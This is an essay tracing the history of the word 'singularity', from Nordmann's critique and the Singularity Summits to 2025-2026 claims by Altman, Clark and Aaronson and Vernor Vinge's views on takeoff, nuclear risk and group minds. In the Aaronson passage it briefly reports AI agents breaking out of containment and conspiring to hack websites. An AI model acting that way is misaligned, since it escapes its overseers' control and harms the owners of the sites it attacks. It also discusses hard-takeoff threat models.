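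He added that even if progress had accelerated, nobody could assume that the pattern would continue. Moore's law had held partly because chip makers adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to meet it, and they expected it to reach physical limits. Singularitarians extended the law indefinitely and applied it to other fields. Nordmann's example was a device that lets people send signals from the brain to a computer. Users could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. If that growth continued, such communication would be as fast as speech by 2020. But users had to concentrate hard to send each bit, and engineers could not remove that limit without knowing far more about how particular thoughts correspond to processes in the brain.

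Nordmann blamed the idea's popularity partly on the way experts from different fields work together. A physiologist and an electronics engineer cannot check each other's claims, so they take them on trust, and neither has much reason to challenge an exciting story that helps to fund them both. He thought that, as a result, people argued about imaginary technologies and neglected the moral problems of existing ones.

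Readers answered Nordmann on the magazine's website in 2009. One, posting as TomC, listed dozens of changes since about 1957, from container shipping to magnetic resonance imaging. His better point was that a history of acceleration is only supporting evidence for a singularity, "not a necessary condition". He argued that a singularity depends on whether people can build an AI that improves itself, which Nordmann had hardly discussed. TomC was right about Vinge's version, because a superhuman mind could arrive after decades of slow progress. Nordmann's argument is stronger against the predicted dates, which Kurzweil and Vinge had both derived largely from trends in computing.

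### The Singularity Summits

Kurzweil founded the Singularity Summit in 2006 with the investor Peter Thiel and Tyler Emerson, who had a background in philanthropy. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, hosted it. The announcement *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008) describes an audience from business, science, technology, philanthropy and the arts. The first summit, at Stanford, cost $110,000, according to a comment beneath the announcement, and the institute and its sponsors paid for all of it. At the second, in San Francisco in September 2007, the transhumanist James Hughes warned about the dangers of machine minds. His *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (2007) considered minds greater than human very likely within fifty years and called for several steps to stop them threatening everyone else.

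These early Summits attracted press coverage but raised little money, so the institute charged for admission to the third, on 25 October 2008 at the Montgomery Theater in San Jose. Thiel was among the donors who promised two dollars for every dollar spent on registration. *IEEE Spectrum* was a partner, and the listed speakers included Zorpette, Marvin Minsky, Intel's chief technology officer Justin Rattner, and Vinge, whom the organisers billed as "author of original paper on the technological Singularity". Their announcement quoted the opening of his 1993 essay, including the sentence about "entities with greater than human intelligence", so it gave readers the word's original definition.

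*The Singularity will go mainstream* (Wood, 2008) describes the day from the audience. Bob Pisani, a correspondent for the financial news network CNBC, questioned Vinge on stage. Vinge said he still expected the singularity by 2030, "barring major human disasters". He advised planners to compare scenarios instead of extending trend lines, which fit poorly with the graphs Kurzweil was showing at the same event. He also said that hundreds of thousands of people were bringing the singularity closer without realising it, because each small improvement in their own fields paid well.

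The science journalist John Horgan told the audience that progress had been flat in nuclear fusion, gene therapy, the treatment of mental illness, the "war on cancer" and the effort to end infectious diseases. He accused advocates of using "rhetoric that is more appropriate to religion than science", and worried that this would damage science's standing when it needed public support. Kurzweil agreed that not every technology grows exponentially, but said that those that become information sciences do, and that medicine was becoming one. He had extended the graphs from his book, many of which stopped around 2002, to 2007. Wood found this persuasive, but it answers only part of Horgan's objection. Most of Horgan's examples were medical, and even if the graphs showed that information technologies were improving quickly, that would not establish that patients would recover sooner as a result.

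Wood left convinced that within a few years people would consider a long-term business plan or political agenda incompetent if it ignored the singularity. He treated whether a singularity would happen as a separate question.

Vinge returned for the 2012 Summit and gave a talk called "Who's Afraid of First Movers?". The programme had broadened by then. *Singularity Summit*, a list of talks kept by MIRI, as the host institute was later named, includes a question session with the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman and a talk on viruses by the science writer Carl Zimmer. The transcript of Vinge's talk (Vinge, 2012) shows that the moderator still introduced him by referring to his "well-known and often-cited 1993 essay".

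### Singularity University

Peter Diamandis, who ran prize competitions for inventors as head of the X Prize Foundation, had also spoken at the 2008 Summit. The next year he and Kurzweil founded Singularity University, which Kurzweil announced at a TED conference. According to the encyclopedia article *Singularity Group*, the university began as a nonprofit with Diamandis as its first chairman. It offered a ten-week summer course for people who wanted to use technology to tackle global challenges. Its founding partners and sponsors included Google, Nokia, Autodesk, LinkedIn and the biotechnology company Genentech. Google gave $1.5 million a year but later ended the grant. In 2013 a new for-profit company, Singularity Education Group, took over.

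Vinge gave a talk there in 2012 under the title "Group Minds", which he included in the list of talks on his website.

The business still operates from Mountain View, California. In August 2025 it announced plans to sell online courses, starting with "Exponential Primer". In the announcement, Newsfile's *Singularity University* (2025), it describes itself as an education company for leaders, "powered by exponential technologies". This description draws on Kurzweil's half of the idea, exponential growth, and doesn't mention the greater-than-human minds that led Vinge to choose the word "singularity".

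### The word in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the people building advanced AI were using the word for events they believed had already begun. That June Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) that "we are past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". He called researchers' use of AI to speed up AI research a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. He expected superintelligence, but thought the 2030s might not be wildly different in the most important ways, since people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit", along a smooth curve that looks vertical from below.

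Altman did not mention Vinge, although he used the same black-hole comparison. He kept Vinge's ideas of superhuman intelligence and runaway progress, but dropped the claims that the human era would end and that no one could predict what came after. The result resembles the soft takeoff that Vinge hoped for but did not expect. Mental Floss' *7 Books That Imagine What Happens After the Singularity* (2026) told general readers that, according to Altman, a future in which AI had surpassed humanity was already here.

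Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, did name Vinge in a lecture to economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. He told them that "the singularity is here" and quoted the 1993 essay's passages on the runaway and on the failure of existing models (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). His evidence included AI solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and a nearly tenfold increase in the code that Anthropic's researchers produced. He defined the singularity as AI speeding up science until people struggle to keep up, and spent most of the lecture on how countries could share the benefits. He promised to discuss the risks, to which Vinge's essay had given far more space, in later newsletters.

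Two days later Quiggin reposted his 2005 review under the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had changed his mind because AI was already doing mathematics that experts had failed to do for decades. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalled that twenty years earlier he and his colleagues would have agreed that they should be alarmed by AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and by AI solving the most famous open problems in mathematics. Both had now happened. In the post, dated 15 September, he concluded that the singularity "has already started; it's just wildly unevenly distributed", and he doubted he would ever again prove a theorem because anyone needed him to.

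He also returned to the complaint Horgan had made in San Jose. He agreed that talk of AI doom sounds like an apocalyptic religion and that Yudkowsky comes across as a messianic prophet. But he argued that people no longer had to trust extrapolations, because they could read the results on the front page.

On 25 November, after AI companies had released proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of the exact exponent of matrix multiplication, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that the past week was much as he had always imagined the beginning of an AI singularity. He hoped it would "merely" affect the part of the world that involves hard mathematics. He didn't name Vinge in either this post or his earlier one, but he stayed closer to Vinge's meaning than Altman had, because he was describing minds that had overtaken people at a kind of thinking and expected that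 mathematicians might need years to understand the proofs.

The business press used the word more loosely. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), a feature in *Fortune*, reported that Silicon Valley leaders believe AI now drives change faster than humans can keep up. Marc Stiegler had a character give nearly the same definition in *Analog* in 1989. By 2026 the word had also become a nickname for the AI industry. *Welcome to December 6, 2026* (Wissner-Gross, 2026), an issue of a daily newsletter, opened with the statement that "the Singularity has started publishing its loss curves", meaning that Anthropic had released data on how its models improve during training.

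Critics objected to how the companies portrayed themselves. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, attacked technology "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Vinge had also called the singularity inevitable, but he doubted that its builders could keep anyone safe.

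## What did Vinge endorse, and what did he keep at a distance?

Vinge kept explaining the singularity for about fifteen years after the 1998 debate, and his definition hardly changed. When Blaschke asked him in 2003 whether his conception had changed (*Vernor Vinge*), he answered that he now weighted the possible routes differently but saw no significant change in the basic idea. He also said the singularity "may not happen at all".

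### The dates

Vinge gave looser dates to *Wired* in 1995 and to the *New York Times* in 2001, but in an interview that *Reason* published in 2007, he returned to the range in his 1993 essay, repeating that he would be surprised by a singularity before 2005 or after 2030. By then 2005 had already passed, and he joked that he would stand by that half of the prediction.

Vinge kept to his forecast of a singularity by 2030 in his June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* essay, "Signs of the Singularity", and again at the Singularity Summit that October. Boing Boing's *Vernor Vinge predicts singularity by 2030* (2009) quoted the same date from an interview with the magazine *h+*. In October 2009, McCauley (2009) asked him in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* whether the forecast was on track. Vinge said it was, but added the condition that no catastrophe such as nuclear war occurred. He gave the same date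 at an AI conference the following July (Vinge, 2010).

In these years Vinge usually called the singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future. This phrase ranks the singularity above other non-catastrophic outcomes but doesn't give its probability, so someone who expected a nuclear war before 2030 could agree. The label is also odd, because Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, had told a futurist conference that the singularity itself could be catastrophic.

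Nobody built a superhuman intelligence before 2005, so Vinge was right about the early limit of his range, which was the easier one to get right. As of December 2026, the later limit is still four years away. AI systems have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. But in his later talks Vinge defined the singularity by creatures that "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension", and mathematics is only one of these dimensions. Altman and Clark, who say that the singularity has begun, use less demanding definitions.

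### Scenarios and trend lines

Vinge had less faith in his dates than their repetition suggests. At the 2012 Summit, he said they depended on Moore's law and on estimates of the brain's computing power. He called both numbers "highly dubious" and said nobody had a good idea of what software would be needed. Wood reported that Vinge had said at the 2008 Summit that "classic trendline analysis is seriously doomed".

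In his *IEEE Spectrum* essay, Vinge replied to Nordmann, who had attacked the extrapolations behind the singularity. Vinge agreed that making outright forecasts from trends invites embarrassment, but he thought two trends still made a singularity possible. One was that life had tended to become more complex over a very long time, a trend humans had begun to extend by building tools for thinking. The other was the improvement of computer hardware, which he expected to continue as long as programmers could exploit it and customers would pay for it.

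Vinge took part of his case against trend lines from Nassim Taleb's book *The Black Swan*. In Locus' *Vernor Vinge* (2008), he explained Taleb's division of the world into "Mediocristan", where ordinary statistics work, and "Extremistan", where surprises can be better or worse than anything in the data. Vinge thought that the more intelligence a situation involves, the deeper it lies in Extremistan. If so, the arrival of superhuman minds is one of the events least suited to prediction from a trend line. In a March 2012 interview for *Wired*, which a blog reposted as *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012), he complained that people praise Taleb and then go back to models they know don't work, because these are easy to use and give definite answers.

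Vinge imagined many scenarios, including the most extreme ones he could bring himself to believe, and then watched for signs of each. He told McCauley that he followed supercomputer simulations of the brain, hardware performance, wearable devices, robotics and networks of embedded processors. In his 2008 essay he borrowed Robin Hanson's image of the tasks that only humans can do as a continent that machines had flooded, leaving only an archipelago by the end of the 1900s. Observers could ask whether any of the remaining tasks was safe from machines.

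Kurzweil, by contrast, extended his curves to predict a date. His method did differ from Vinge's use of scenarios, but less than it seems, because scenarios do not produce dates and Vinge had based his own date of 2030 largely on the same hardware curve.

Vinge was still generous to Kurzweil. He told Reason that Kurzweil and Moravec were the nonfiction writers who most inspired him, and called Moravec "a more radical explorer than just about any science fiction writer". In 2005 he cited books by both men as reasons to hope for a soft takeoff. He also relied on Moravec's 1988 projection that computers would have roughly the raw power of a human brain by 2010, and that year he judged that the hardware still seemed to be on track.

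Moravec objected to the word "singularity" when he met Vinge at the 1982 AI conference. He argued that people who raised their own intelligence in step with the machines would find the transition smooth and intelligible, and said he intended "to ride that curve". Vinge retold the story for decades. In a March 2008 interview, later published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he said he believed more strongly than most people that nobody could see past the singularity. But he conceded that this might be "a moot point" if people became smarter on the way, which limits his claim to people who stay as they are.

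He was less enthusiastic about some favourite transhumanist ideas. In his 2010 notes he wrote that enthusiasts had spent twenty years concentrating on intelligence amplification, uploading and virtual reality, which were only part of what might happen. When an audience member at the 2012 Summit asked about uploading, he said that a perfect brain scan would need breakthroughs radically different from anything known. He thought that once general AI existed, it would be much easier to give a machine enough biographical detail that it believed it was a particular person and convinced others too. Such a machine would not be evidence that anyone had survived the transfer.

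### Hard takeoffs and nuclear war

The *Reason* interviewer remarked that neither Vinge's work nor Kurzweil's seemed to guarantee a pleasant singularity. "Speaking for myself, that's true," Vinge answered. "No guarantees." He thought that if it were a thousand years away, many people, including Benjamin Franklin, would see it as the good result of centuries of human striving. But he was scared that it might come within twenty years.

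Vinge most feared a hard takeoff. In his 2005 talk he described one that takes less than a hundred hours and gives no more warning than an avalanche. He said it might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing success, or at the climax of an arms race. He told Orban that most of his friends thought this terribly unlikely. He found it plausible because early humans had changed their surroundings far faster than other animals could adapt, and because the Slammer computer worm had reached its accessible targets worldwide in about twenty minutes. The worm is weak evidence, since it only had to copy itself, whereas a mind in a hard takeoff would have to keep making discoveries.

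Gizmodo, citing the *IEEE Spectrum* essay, reported that Vinge thought the singularity would probably be a hard takeoff. The passage it quotes refers only to "the possibility of hard takeoff". In 1998, however, Vinge had ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome.

Vinge considered nuclear war the greatest existential threat, especially between states that rely on mutual assured destruction, deterring an attack by threatening to annihilate the attacker. He told *Reason* that fear of nuclear terrorism had made people forget the years from 1970 to 1990, when tens of thousands of weapons might have gone off within days, perhaps without any deliberate political decision. He said a return to such a standoff was very plausible, and that shortages of fresh water and a changing climate would make it worse. He also ranked what could prevent a singularity. Physical disaster came first, then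 a failure to organise the hardware into a mind, and last the chance that Moravec had greatly underestimated the brain.

### A future without the singularity

Vinge thought that anyone with a firm idea of the future should also work out how it might fail to happen. He did this at length for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, on 15 February 2007. According to Brand, in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, he opened by saying that he still considered a singularity in the next few decades the most likely outcome. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, then traced the failure step by step, building on the "Murphy's Counterpoint" of his 1998 replies:

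1. Programmers never learn to exploit very powerful hardware, and their largest projects fail so badly that the sponsors walk away.
2. Customers stop wanting faster machines that nobody can use.
3. Manufacturers slow down, so Moore's law fails even though engineers have met no physical barrier.
4. Research on new materials stagnates, partly because it depended on new generations of computers.

He called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 asking where the singularity was. The account is useful because people can check each step. So far, the opposite of the first step has happened, judging by the jump in code output at Anthropic that Clark reported.

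Vinge offered three scenarios for what might follow the Age of Failed Dreams. In "A Return to MADness", nuclear war ends civilisation in an afternoon. He could think of no other threat "where our genius is so explicitly aimed at our own destruction". In "The Golden Age", the population falls peacefully, everyone reaches a high standard of living, and civilisation lasts for tens of thousands of years. In "The Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly knock civilisation down, and each time it recovers. He found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age.

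As a remedy, he proposed building self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, which would provide both insurance against extinction and knowledge. Humanity has only one history to learn from, so nobody can say how dangerous nuclear deterrence is or how quickly a ruined civilisation recovers. Separate civilisations could compare their histories, much as doctors compare many lives to learn about the risks of diet. The obstacle was the price of reaching orbit, then $5,000 to $10,000 a kilogram, which he wanted to fall at least tenfold. He admitted that cheap launches would come very close to giving people weapons of mass destruction.

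In the 2012 interview, Vinge was more hopeful than most about recovery from a collapse, provided some people survived. He reasoned that survivors would know an advanced civilisation was possible, and that the ruins of cities would be richer in metals than most natural ores, though he made an exception for fossil fuels. He also insisted that the human toll would be ghastly and that avoiding existential threats was "at the top of my to-do list".

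### People and networks thinking together

Vinge did not think governments could make the singularity safe by suppressing research. He told Orban that suppression usually leaves a technology to elites or the military and leaves the planning to self-appointed experts. He preferred to draw on as many people as possible, and over the years this became his main source of hope.

In the Accelerating Change talk, Vinge argued that thousands of researchers were already working on intelligence amplification, many without thinking about the singularity. Their work might not slow the transition, but it could help people keep up with events, and the internet could bring in large numbers of thoughtful advisers. He then reported his friend Mike Gannis's objection that humans carry "millions of years of bloody baggage", whereas a machine designed from scratch might be far less destructive. Vinge accepted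 this as a real danger, but answered that researchers should work in public and spread the benefits widely, because humanity as a whole was "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom".

Taken literally, that remark would mean the singularity had already happened. Vinge partly acknowledged this difficulty in his 2008 essay, where he wrote that a superhuman mind made up of people and their networks would leave the most room for argument about whether a singularity had happened.

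His interest grew with the internet. He told *Reason* that the most intriguing recent trend was the way people, networks, computers and databases were working together, and he hoped that Google, eBay and Wikipedia were early signs of something more spectacular. In summer 2012 he gave his talk "Group Minds" at Singularity University, where he classified the ways ordinary people could combine their thinking to solve problems at new speed and scale. His host, Brad Templeton, wrote in *Vernor Vinge on Group Minds* that Vinge thought such tools might offer a path to the singularity that was "more probably benign".

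Vinge gave his reasons at the Summit later that year. He had once looked down on crowdsourcing, but the world's seven billion people were already "machines" able to pass the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can converse like a human. Some players of an online game were better than trained molecular biologists at predicting how proteins fold. Volunteers had finished a task in 100 hours that its organisers expected to take about a year. He saw a good chance that humans plus the internet would be the "first mover", the first superhuman intelligence, and could then guide the others safely.

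An audience member asked how the crowd would reduce the risks of the other routes. Vinge said he was tempted not to answer, because the question's difficulty was itself a reason to want a group mind. His case is weakest here, because his examples were narrow tasks with organisers who knew what they wanted, while a crowd that had to guide a superhuman machine would first need to agree on its aims. The crowd also hasn't moved first so far, since AI systems made the advances that alarmed Aaronson in 2026.

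In 2012, Vinge was most scared of the route he called Digital Gaia, the network of processors in everyday objects. He feared that such a world would be as unstable as the financial markets, and he had no idea how to prevent it. But in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, he also said that the same prospect might help people live together, since economic ties already lead them to trust strangers thousands of miles away.

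### Living forever

Vinge supported the transhumanist hope for much longer lives. In the Long Now talk, he called longevity research perhaps one of the most important undertakings for humanity's long-term safety, because people who might still be alive in 500 years would have reason to plan that far ahead. In the 2012 *Wired* interview, he sided with Kurzweil against essayists who say that a wise person accepts a limit to life. He said that a thousand-year lifespan would do society "a great deal of good" and that people could probably achieve it without a singularity.

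In the last part of his 1993 essay, Vinge saw a dilemma in living forever, even in the best outcome he could imagine. A mind that stays at the same capacity can absorb only so much variety, and within a few millennia it would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a human being. A mind can avoid this by continuing to grow, but when it has become great enough and looks back, he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?"

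He argued the second half in his 1995 interview with Kelly. He said a person who doubled in intellect and emotion might or might not still be the same person, but growing as far beyond oneself as an adult is beyond a zygote was "beginning to sound like death again". Kelly objected that it sounded like birth. Vinge agreed, but said it was still "the end of Kevin Kelly". In his image of the thimble of dye, the bathwater is still quite blue and the swimming pool keeps some of the colour, but in the Atlantic it is all but gone. The loss is gradual, so on this picture nobody can point to the moment when the person ended.

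The argument is strong against anyone who wants to live forever unchanged, but less conclusive about growth. In 1993 Vinge had written that the later being would be everything the original was and vastly more, which suggests that the original survives as a part. Whether that counts as survival depends on whether being the same person requires an unbroken history or requires that the original make up enough of the later being. Vinge noted in 2012 that most adults feel they are the same person they were at five, despite everything they have learned since. He did not mean to discourage anyone, and said the singularity was "ideally set up" to supply the growth that a very long life would need. He added that such questions arose only because people could now discuss the ancient wish to live forever with some realism.

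### Labels and memberships

Vinge is not known to have called himself a transhumanist, an Extropian or a Singularitarian, or to have held a post in their organisations. His own list of nonfiction and talks mentions no such post, although a bibliography would not necessarily include one.

Other people attached labels to him. Danaylov (2011), in *Vernor Vinge*, introduced him as "arguably the second most recognized singularitarian". After the Long Now talk, Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Vinge* described him as an advocate of the foundation's mission to get self-sustaining groups of people off the Earth. He had argued for such settlements, but that did not make him a member of the foundation.

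Vinge gave an interview to *h+*, which Reason's *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity and the End of Humanity* called "the transhumanist mag of record". He also spoke at the Summits and at Singularity University, and *The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted his essay. None of this shows whether he accepted or rejected the transhumanist programme as a whole. His politics also overlapped with the Extropians'. He told Prometheus (1999), a libertarian newsletter, that if technology got stuck, libertarian arrangements would offer the best chance of a good life that lasted, a view people can hold without being Extropians.

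Vinge was more explicit about religion. When Blaschke asked in 2003 how the singularity might affect religious thinking, Vinge said he would prefer it to have no effect before it happened, because "religious claims do not need new clothing". In 2010 he noted that anyone who popularised the singularity would meet journalists who called it a "Rapture of the Nerds". He replied that Digital Gaia, in which everyday objects seem to wake up, was closer to animism than to apocalypse, and that such comparisons were easy to make because technology had begun to bear on the deepest questions about the mind.
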